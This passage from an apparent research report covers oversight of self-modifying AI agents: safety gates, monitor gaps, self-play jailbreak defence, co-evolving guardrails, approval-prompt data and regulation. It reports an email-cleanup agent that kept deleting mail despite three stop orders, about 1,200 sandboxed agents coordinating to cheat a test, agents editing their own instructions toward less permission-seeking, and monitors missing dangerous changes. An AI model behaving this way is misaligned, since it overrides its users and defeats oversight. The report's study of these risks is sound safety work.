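### Five gates for humanoid robots

A bad update to a robot can injure someone. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) propose that every update to a humanoid robot should pass five gates in order, with the cheaper checks first:

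1. A trust region rejects any update that changes the robot too much at once.
2. A simulator or a learned model of the world predicts how the updated robot would behave.
3. A monotonicity check rejects the update if a protected safety skill would get worse.
4. An alignment check compares the robot's new objectives with what its operators and users want.
5. The system commits the update.

The fifth gate is the commit itself, so only four of the gates are checks. People can pause the whole process, return the robot to an earlier state or lock critical components, such as a proven walking controller.

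The size limit in the first check would depend on uncertainty. For example, after someone replaces a robot's gripper, the robot's model of its own body is out of date, so the gate would allow only small changes to how the robot grasps things. The gate would allow larger changes as the robot gains experience with the new gripper.

Nobody has tested the full sequence, which Nguyen and colleagues assembled from separate lines of research. Some of the pieces work on real robots. In one experiment, a humanoid learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles under training that kept its exploration within safety limits. Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid that enforces the monotonicity check, but Tayebati and colleagues' replay of successful cases is a close software equivalent and gives the idea some support from outside robotics.

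Several gates in a row are much safer than one only if they make different mistakes. If four independent checks each missed 20% of harmful updates, 0.16% would pass all four. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the robot's body can affect every other safety mechanism, so checks that share this error could all miss the same updates. Software gates that use one language model as the judge at every stage have the same problem.

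### What Sheth and colleagues propose

Sheth and colleagues suggest several ways to oversee open-ended systems. They describe them as research directions, not complete solutions, and they don't test them.

In layered oversight, monitors that cost little to run screen every change and pass worrying ones to more capable reviewers that cost more. This leaves the reviewers with much less to read. If a monitor flagged 1% of a million changes, a person could read the 10,000 flagged ones in about ten months. But nobody reviews the dangerous changes that the first monitor misses. If 100 of the changes were dangerous and the monitor caught 80, the other 20 would go through however careful the human reviewer was.

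Complexity budgets limit how much an agent can change, or how much more complex it can become, from one version to the next. They would keep individual changes readable. But if each version could be 2% more complex than its parent, a lineage could still become almost five times as complex in 80 steps, so the whole lineage would also need a budget.

In bounded exploration, the system searches only near behavior that people already know to be safe. This requires measuring the distance between behaviors. Engineers can define such distances fairly well for a robot arm. For language, Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could estimate them. The boundary also has to stay in place, because if it moved outward with every accepted version, the population could reach any behavior in small steps. However, a fixed boundary would limit the population's ability to make discoveries, which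 is the reason for building such a population.

Sheth and colleagues also propose overseers that evolve alongside the agents and learn to judge new kinds of output. They would combine these with principles that the system must never violate, even though no list can cover every kind of harm. Other researchers have started to test safeguards that change.

### Experiments with safeguards that learn

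In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model against its own attacks. As the attacker, the model disguised harmful requests as innocent ones and made harmless requests look suspicious. As the defender, it had to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. A separate model, WildGuard, judged each exchange. As the defender learned to resist one trick, the attacker had an incentive to find another.

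The table compares this method with ordinary safety training on a fixed set of attacks, for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model trained. Both methods included the same kind of extra training to keep the model helpful.

| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests that worked, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Disguised harmful requests that worked, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
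| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play made the model clearly safer than fixed attacks did, but also slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. It also kept the attacks varied: no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play, while an attacker trained against an unchanging defender used a single tactic 86% of the time. Overseers who test a population with one fixed set of attacks may therefore miss many other kinds of attack.

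More than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still got past the defense, and an attack method that spreads a request over several messages succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. One Llama model also became less helpful. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would answer every prompt safely if the game reached an equilibrium, in which neither role could gain by changing its strategy. They acknowledge that an equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and "safely" in the theorem means that the judge considers the answer safe.

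In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) updated an agent's safeguards as it worked through 1,024 tasks in order, without changing its language model. After each task, the system revised its safety instructions, memories, skills and permission policies. Less often, it retrained a guard model that judges risky actions. The updates could use only information from tasks the agent had already finished.

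| Safeguards | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Fixed rules and guard | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Updated rules, fixed guard | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| Updated rules and guard | 14.0% | 76.1% |

The updated safeguards halved the rate of unsafe outcomes compared with fixed ones. The agent also completed many more tasks, so it didn't become safer simply by refusing to act. This result is probably the clearest evidence that safety rules can improve with experience.

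But the conditions were favorable. After every task, the benchmark provided an official verdict on what had gone wrong, which real users rarely do. More than half of the tasks came from just six scenarios, so lessons from early tasks were likely to fit later ones. The agent's model also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a changing constraint can keep pace with a changing agent.

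*SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that changes both the agent and its safeguards. When it revises the safeguards, it edits one component at a time, tests the old and new versions on the same tasks, and stores the information needed to undo the edit. This makes it easier to find which edit caused a problem, but editing one component at a time limits how quickly the safeguards can catch up with the agent.

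### Whether the constraint itself can be trusted

The main objection to safety constraints that change with the agents is that they can get worse, or come to suit the agents they are supposed to restrain. *SHE* (2026) provides good evidence that they can get worse. In its tests, automatic updates made some safety systems better at blocking attacks but could also make them less safe in ordinary use or less useful under attack.

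Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, present a system that writes small programs to check whether an agent's actions are safe, then stores, combines and reuses them. They found that, on average, more than 20% of the newly written programs contained security vulnerabilities, and in one group half did. Without an audit, such a system could pass a vulnerability on to every later program that reused the code.

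A separate auditing agent reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 44.8% to 8.2% in one group and from 15.9% to 1.9% in another. These figures depend on a language model that looked for ten types of vulnerability, so they exclude faults that it missed or didn't look for. The inherited part of the system contributed little to its accuracy. When Yang and colleagues removed the step that retrieves and combines old programs, the main accuracy score fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

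Direct evidence that agents reshape their own constraints is scarcer, but they plausibly could. Cheng and colleagues derive their safety rules from records of what the agent did. If those records left out the agent's worst actions, the rules would adapt to a safer agent than the real one. In their experiment, the benchmark's verdicts provided an independent check.

A constraint can also drift without any influence from the agents. Suppose an overseer accepts any version whose rate of unsafe actions is at most 10% higher than its parent's. A lineage that starts at a rate of 1% could reach 6.7% after 20 accepted versions without breaking the rule. If the overseer instead compared each version with the original, it would never accept a rate above 1.1%.

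This is the argument for a fixed core or an outside anchor, and each of these experiments had one. In Liu and colleagues' self-play, the judge didn't learn from the game. Cheng and colleagues penalized the guard for moving away from its initial version, which slows drift but doesn't set a firm limit. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) goes further and keeps every safeguard where the agent can't modify it, including the sandboxes, the network limits and a scan for reward hacking. It still recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

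An outside supervisor is a weaker safeguard if it depends on the agent's cooperation. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a supervising language model analyzes the agent's past behavior each round and adds feedback to the agent's instructions, and a rules file requires the agent to read and apply this feedback. This may work well while the agent follows instructions, but a limit on network access would hold even if it stopped.

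The experiments give only indirect evidence that a co-evolving constraint needs an anchor. None of them ran such a constraint for a long time with and without its anchor to see whether it drifted only when the anchor was missing. Yang and colleagues' audit comes closest, since it compares safeguards before and after an independent check.

A fixed core also keeps its mistakes. Wang and Qi's diversity gate never changed, but it didn't account for imbalance. In *Infinity Machine*, agents couldn't edit the scorers, but two of the scorers people had written had flaws that agents exploited for a full iteration before anyone corrected them. When Liu and colleagues replaced their judge with a newer one, the trained model improved on eight of 11 safety measures, so the first judge had been limiting the model's safety.

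Somebody therefore has to be able to change the core, but it is probably safest to make this difficult and keep the decision away from the agents. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* allows an edit to the evaluator only when the evaluator's verdicts differ from those of a real-world evaluator. In *Infinity Machine*, a new evaluator has no effect until a person approves it. In the system's optional autonomous mode, three checks replace that person: a calibration on known cases, an attempt to exploit the evaluator, and an independent repeat of the final result. Wu and colleagues add that approval under an old evaluator doesn't authorize a change to the evaluator itself, which needs a separate justification.

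A person could realistically review proposed changes to the core if they are rare. If one step in 10,000 included such a proposal, a run of a million steps would produce 100 proposals. At two hours each, one reviewer could examine them all in five weeks.

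## Observations of self-modifying agents and human approval in actual use

Outside the laboratory, many people already run agents that can edit their own instructions without waiting for approval. Researchers know about these agents mainly from owners' anecdotes, posts on one social network and figures that companies publish about their own products. Such evidence can reveal problems that test designers did not anticipate, but it seldom includes a comparison group, so it is weak evidence about causes. *Agents of Chaos* acknowledges that little is known about which failures occur when agents run continuously and can modify their own state.

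### OpenClaw agents and their instruction files

OpenClaw, first released in November 2025, connects a language model to its owner's messaging apps and other tools and keeps running between conversations. According to Hugging Face's first-hand account, *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, the agent keeps its standing instructions in seven text files on subjects such as its identity, tools and user. It also keeps a folder of daily notes, and it updates both the files and the notes on its own. The agent starts each session by reading its notes from that day and the day before, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026).

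One of the seven files, SOUL.md, sets the agent's tone, opinions and boundaries. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* states that the program loads this file in normal sessions, so one edit can affect everything the agent does afterwards. The agent can also change its settings and its skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and tools. But lispmeister's *Making OpenClaw Self-Aware* (2026) points out that it doesn't reliably rewrite its core algorithms or its model's weights. An OpenClaw agent is therefore more like one agent that keeps overwriting itself than an archive of competing versions.

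SOUL.md, as it appears in AussieClaw's third-party guide *What Is SOUL.md?*, instructs the agent to update its files and to tell the user if it changes SOUL.md. The user has no chance to reject a change beforehand and is notified only if the agent follows the instruction.

An owner who writes as Seeking Gradient published part of an agent's memory file. An entry for 17 February 2026 records that three instruction files now included "default-to-action autonomy and reduced permission-seeking". According to another entry, the owner prefers the agent to handle tasks before asking, so the owner may well have requested the change. If so, the agent asked less often because its owner found its questions tiresome. That is a more ordinary cause than selection or a flaw in the model, and probably a common one.

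There is also a story about an agent that added rules to its own configuration and ran for two weeks before anybody noticed. OpenClaw's design would allow this, but the story is hard to trace to any first-hand account, so it shouldn't count as evidence.

### The agent that deleted email

A better-documented case involves Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026, Yue asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. It started deleting emails anyway. Screenshots described by the software developer Simon Willison show Yue telling the agent to stop three times in about two minutes while it carried on. Yue then ran to the computer to shut it down, according to Fortune (2026).

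Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Fortune reported that it deleted the entire inbox, Particle.news gave a smaller figure in its title, *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a conversation that has grown too long for the model to read at once. In Yue's account, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost. This is plausible, but according to CoClaw, a site that reviewed the public record, nobody has independently confirmed it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also tried to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files, and told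 another user that one might have been left.

Under either explanation, the approval gate was only a sentence that the agent had to remember and obey. If the email account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, forgetting the sentence would have done no harm. Testing didn't reveal the weakness because the same instruction had worked for weeks in a small trial inbox that never triggered compaction. If Yue's explanation is right, a gate on deliberate self-modifications wouldn't have helped, because routine memory management removed the instruction without anyone proposing a change.

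In other cases, it isn't clear whether the agent acted on its own. After an OpenClaw agent caused trouble across several open-source projects, Willison thought it could have done so unprompted, but added that its owner could easily have told it to.

### How much of Moltbook is autonomous

The same uncertainty affects research on Moltbook, the social network for agents on which Wang and colleagues drew for their trilemma. It opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting while people watch. Joining involves a small self-modification. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), Moltbook instructs an OpenClaw agent to add a recurring task to its own HEARTBEAT.md file. Every 30 minutes, the agent then downloads further instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them. An owner who approved the original edit would have approved whatever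 the server sends later, since Moltbook can change those instructions without another edit to the agent's files.

People also shape the agents directly by writing the files that set their beliefs, personality and posting rules. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) therefore describes the agents as closer to "directed personas" than independent actors. People can also post through an agent's account themselves.

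In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of agents' posts to separate the agents' own activity from activity prompted by their owners. An agent left alone checks Moltbook on a schedule, while an owner may prompt it at any moment. Li therefore calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as signs of autonomy and values above 1 as signs of human influence.

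Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena to the agents that started them, none of which was clearly autonomous. The posts about founding a religion or opposing humanity, which attracted most of the attention, came overwhelmingly from agents that seemed to be prompted by humans.

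The percentages are less certain than the general point. An agent that checks the site every four hours but posts only when it finds something interesting might leave gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 36 hours. Its coefficient would be about 1.15, so Li would classify it as human-influenced even if no human had intervened. Li sought support for the classification in a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed its owner to log it in again. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents active in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that their owners were attentive, but not that the owners prompted the posts. Li also found no association between timing and other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. Li concludes that these signs reflect different kinds of influence, but the result would also be consistent with a poor timing measure.

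Even so, the viral posts are poor evidence of what agents do on their own. A security lapse at Moltbook revealed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled its claimed 1.5 million agents, and Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the sample.

### What changed on Moltbook over time

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook's first weeks and found little change after the initial rush. The average topic of each day's posts soon stabilized, while individual posts remained varied. To test whether agents learned from votes, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and compared the next ten with the three most popular and three least popular of them. Agents' posts moved no closer to their popular ones than they would have with randomly shuffled votes. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more like it either.

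*Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, by Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), covers a much longer period, from January to June, and 13.5 million posts and comments. They measured how much an agent's posts in one week differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means identical text and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. A typical Reddit user scored 0.79 and a typical Moltbook agent 0.49. The agents' scores fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while Reddit users' scores didn't fall. Agents also became slightly more similar to one another, but this trend was weaker and not statistically significant when the researchers compared agents of different ages in the same week.

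These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues checked whether an agent's average topic moved, while Lai and colleagues checked whether its range of topics shrank, which can happen without the average moving. The conflict over votes is harder to resolve, because *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarizes other research in which agents did shift towards the kind of content that earned upvotes and away from their assigned roles.

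Lai and colleagues' result is closer to the loss of variety in Wang and colleagues' theorem, although here output narrowed despite frequent human input. It doesn't measure safety drift, because narrower output isn't necessarily less safe. Of the 53 owners of relatively distinctive agents who answered a survey, about 94% had changed their agent's setup. Owners of agents with varied output intervened about as often as the others but were more likely to say they valued originality (69% versus 39%). They were also more likely to have changed the model settings, tools or sources of information in their latest adjustment.

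In interviews, one owner complained that an agent gave identical replies to different posts, while another didn't much care what the agent wrote as long as it earned points. The quality of human input may therefore matter more than its frequency. Lai and colleagues can't show that the owners caused the difference, because they picked agents whose output was already distinctive, and fewer than one in five of the owners they contacted gave a usable answer.

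### Little sign of selection among deployed agents

None of these studies found selection among the agents. To detect it, researchers would need to know which agents' files people copied to make new agents, and whether the copied agents differed from the rest in some trait. Moltbook's public posts don't contain that information. Three quarters of the agents that Li first classified as autonomous later vanished from the sample, but this would change the population's traits only if agents with certain traits were more likely to vanish, and Li didn't test for this.

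Instructions and tools could also spread between unrelated agents. 10a Labs classified 228,684 Moltbook posts and found 3,378 that were explicitly malicious, including attempts to make agents install untrusted skills or run dangerous commands. Many of these appeared in ordinary discussions of how to build and run agents. Agents were therefore exposed to harmful material, but 10a Labs did not count how many acted on it.

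Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a clearer case of methods spreading. They found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test. The agents coordinated as a population but did not evolve, because they passed on techniques without producing new versions of themselves.

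The lack of evidence for selection is only mildly reassuring, since hardly anyone has looked for it. People who share instruction files and skills that work well may already be selecting for certain traits without intending to.

### AlphaEvolve's programs at Google

Google has used evolved programs in its own business since before OpenClaw existed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators score the results, and further proposals build on the best programs. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve evolves programs for people to use and doesn't evolve the agent that writes them.

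The table combines figures from that announcement and from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year later. Descriptions of the tests for the scheduling rule and the Gemini routine come from VentureBeat.

| What Google used | How it was checked | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| rule for assigning jobs in data centers | simulator based on past workloads | recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
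| change to a circuit in an AI chip | verification that the circuit still worked correctly | removes unnecessary bits; no figure given |
| routine for multiplying matrices in Gemini | running time on real chips | routine 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
| storage rule in the Spanner database | no check described | 20% less data written per request |

These are useful gains, and the scheduling rule had been in use for more than a year by May 2025. But the company reported these figures itself, and they describe its successes. Neither announcement includes the number of evolved programs that failed after deployment.

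The announcements also give little detail about human review. Google DeepMind stresses that AlphaEvolve writes readable code, which engineers can interpret, debug and deploy more easily, and VentureBeat notes that such code can go through a company's existing review process. The announcements don't name the people who approved each program or report how often they rejected one. They therefore show that engineers were able to review the results, but not how much the review contributed.

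Engineers probably accepted AlphaEvolve's designs in large part because they could verify them automatically. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called one of its circuit designs "counterintuitive". Engineers can accept such a design without fully understanding why it is efficient, as long as they can verify that it gives the right answers. No comparable check exists for whether an agent will still accept correction after it modifies itself.

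The review is also easier to organize than approval of every evolutionary step because people need to examine only the program they want to use. AlphaEvolve can generate and discard the other candidates without anyone reading them. Approval at release suits AlphaEvolve because a discarded scheduling rule can't do anything, whereas an agent can do damage while still a candidate. The faster routine creates one small feedback loop, because it helps train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve relies on.

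Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, as announced in Beyer (2026), *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. Customers write their own evaluator and run it on their own computers. Google Cloud's documentation, *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, recommends three automatic gates that check a candidate's structure, verify it and then score it. In the workflow InfoQ (2026) describes, deployment directly follows the search, so any human review is up to the customer.

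### How people use approval prompts

The best figures on how people handle approval requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until recently asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. This rose to more than 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary on the personal website jc-aiwiki. They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving actions in advance. Anthropic acknowledges, in text reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), that some of the change may have come from users adjusting the cautious default settings to their taste.

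Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't a fault in itself. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

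Anthropic's figures also show how far the two kinds of reviewer made the same mistakes.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that a person reviewing commands after an automatic check will catch what it misses.

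The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Its evidence from real use also favors auto mode but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

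In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. People still receive a prompt in some cases, such as after the model blocks three actions in a row. Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may often reject a plan because they want something different, not because they see a danger, but they evidently read the plans. Asking people to approve a few substantial changes may therefore get more careful answers than asking them to approve every command. Reviewing the Darwin Gödel Machine's six new agents a day would be closer to the first case, although nobody has measured how well people judge changes to an agent's own code.

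Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed human steering or contributions. This figure measures how often the AI needed help, which is different from how often people checked its changes for safety or approved them. A person may step in because the AI has misunderstood the task or written poor code, without looking for anything unsafe. Engineers may also have approved the other 12% before use, even though those changes needed no help.

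## Rules and proposals on which changes need human approval

One of the strictest proposals for human approval came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. Chinese officials welcomed the statement, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but it has no legal force.

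### What counts as an AI improving itself

The rule in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* also covers new AI systems of similar or greater ability. An agent therefore can't avoid the rule by building a better agent instead of editing itself, so the rule also covers archives of evolving agents.

It is less clear what "itself" refers to. In AIDE², one agent rewrites another but stays the same, so no single agent improves itself, although the whole system does. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the same question about groups of agents that are all copies of one trained model.

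The rule also leaves open whether a person must approve each change or only the run as a whole.

| System | If a person must approve each change | If approving the whole run is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | breach | probably no breach |
| AIDE² | breach, if "itself" means the whole system | probably no breach |
| OpenClaw | breach when an agent edits its own instructions unasked | no breach if the owner knowingly allowed such edits |
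| AlphaEvolve | mostly outside the rule, because it evolves programs for people to use | mostly outside the rule |
| Claude's supervised work on Anthropic's next models | depends on whether people approve each contribution | no breach |

OpenClaw is the clearest case among systems in everyday use. Telling its agents to ask before changing their instruction files wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the rule concerns what a system is able to do. An owner would have to lock the files so that an agent couldn't change them alone. The word "assistance" makes the rule stricter still, because someone who approves a two-week run and then leaves it alone has given approval but not much help.

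Read literally, the rule would also forbid an assistant from saving a note that improves its later answers. The signatories probably didn't intend that, but they gave no test for distinguishing such a note from a rewrite of the evaluator. A workable version would need one, such as the rules for choosing critical steps described earlier. A later declaration from the same dialogues prioritizes cyberattacks and biological misuse and mentions loss of control as a further challenge, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

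### Laws that approve a plan for future changes

For products that change after approval, laws in the European Union and the United States already let a company describe certain changes in advance and then make them without seeking approval again.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43(4) says that changes the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment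 don't count as substantial.

In the United States, a 2022 law lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol.

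Two invented products illustrate this. One is an agent that ranks job applicants in the EU. Its provider's plan lets it adjust the weight of each qualification every month, as long as its rankings match experienced recruiters' choices at least 85% of the time and the shares of men and women it shortlists differ by no more than three percentage points. The other is American software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows retraining every three months, as long as the new version finds at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed test set and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy scans.

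| Product | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent | monthly adjustment, with 87% agreement and a two-point gap | passes, because the plan covers it |
| Hiring agent | writes itself a tool that searches applicants' social media, which affects its accuracy and fairness | needs a new assessment |
| Hiring agent | starts retrying failed downloads | passes although nobody planned it, because it affects neither compliance nor purpose |
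| Stroke software | retraining, after which it finds 94% of strokes and wrongly flags 8% of healthy scans | passes, because the plan covers it |
| Stroke software | retraining, after which it finds only 91% of strokes | fails the protocol, so the plan doesn't allow its release |
| Stroke software | starts detecting tumors as well | needs a new application, because its medical purpose has changed |

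The two systems differ in who gives approval. The FDA reviews the stroke software's plan. In the EU, the provider of a hiring agent does its own conformity assessment, so a "new assessment" may not involve anyone outside the company.

US law also guards against one kind of gradual decline. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally cleared. This keeps small losses from adding up, as they did when the overseer compared each agent only with its parent.

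Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, mainly while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. A recruiter could therefore reject a hiring agent's ranking of applicants but would have no right to approve or reject the agent's next version.

These high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A hiring agent on sale today may therefore not have to meet them yet.

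Neither law would have required anyone to approve the changes in the experiments described earlier. The AI Act exempts systems that exist only for scientific research and most development and testing before a product goes on sale, while the FDA's rules cover medical devices. Both laws control what reaches users, but a company can let a population evolve in its own laboratory without submitting a plan to anyone.

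### Company thresholds for AI that improves AI

The companies themselves write the main rules that apply inside their laboratories. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a framework that calls for stronger safeguards once AI contributes enough to AI research.

| Framework | Threshold | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 version, "High" | a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | stronger security | company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
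| OpenAI, April 2025 version, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | the same |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past, or can replace any Google team working on improving AI at similar cost | stronger security, and a reviewed safety case before release or large-scale internal use | an internal governance body |
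| Anthropic, July 2026 version | a model could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | closer monitoring of AI development, security research, alignment tests and risk reports | the company, with some outside review |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

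The thresholds are hard to compare because they measure different things. OpenAI's example for "Critical" is a generation of progress in four weeks instead of about 20, a fivefold speedup. Anthropic's pace threshold is a twofold speedup, but reaching it triggers a milder response. Google DeepMind's threshold for faster progress has no number, so its staff must judge what "substantially" means.

OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, describes the first model to reach any "Critical" threshold, which was for cybersecurity, not self-improvement. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This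 would add a check during training as well as at release, but OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases.

Anthropic's old policy committed the company to pausing development if required safeguards weren't ready (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. Anthropic (2026) says it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, can request an outside review of its risk reports.

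#### Anthropic's threshold in practice

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is over. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

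METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already examined the question with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a speedup of 1.97 times, just short of two, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

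By the time AI doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it would already have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress depends on computing power as well as on better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the discovery of better methods has to speed up by perhaps two to three times to double the overall pace. Discovery in turn depends on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates about ten times. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a company could cross a modest-looking threshold well after its way of working had changed completely.

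Salvaggio is more skeptical because benchmarks favor tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress on those tasks may not extend to everything self-improvement requires. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

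Crossing the threshold doesn't require a person to approve each change. Anthropic's plan for this stage includes recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behavior by people or AI systems. These records would let the company trace a bad change afterwards, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs did, but the change could still take effect before anyone had read it.

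### The November 2026 proposals

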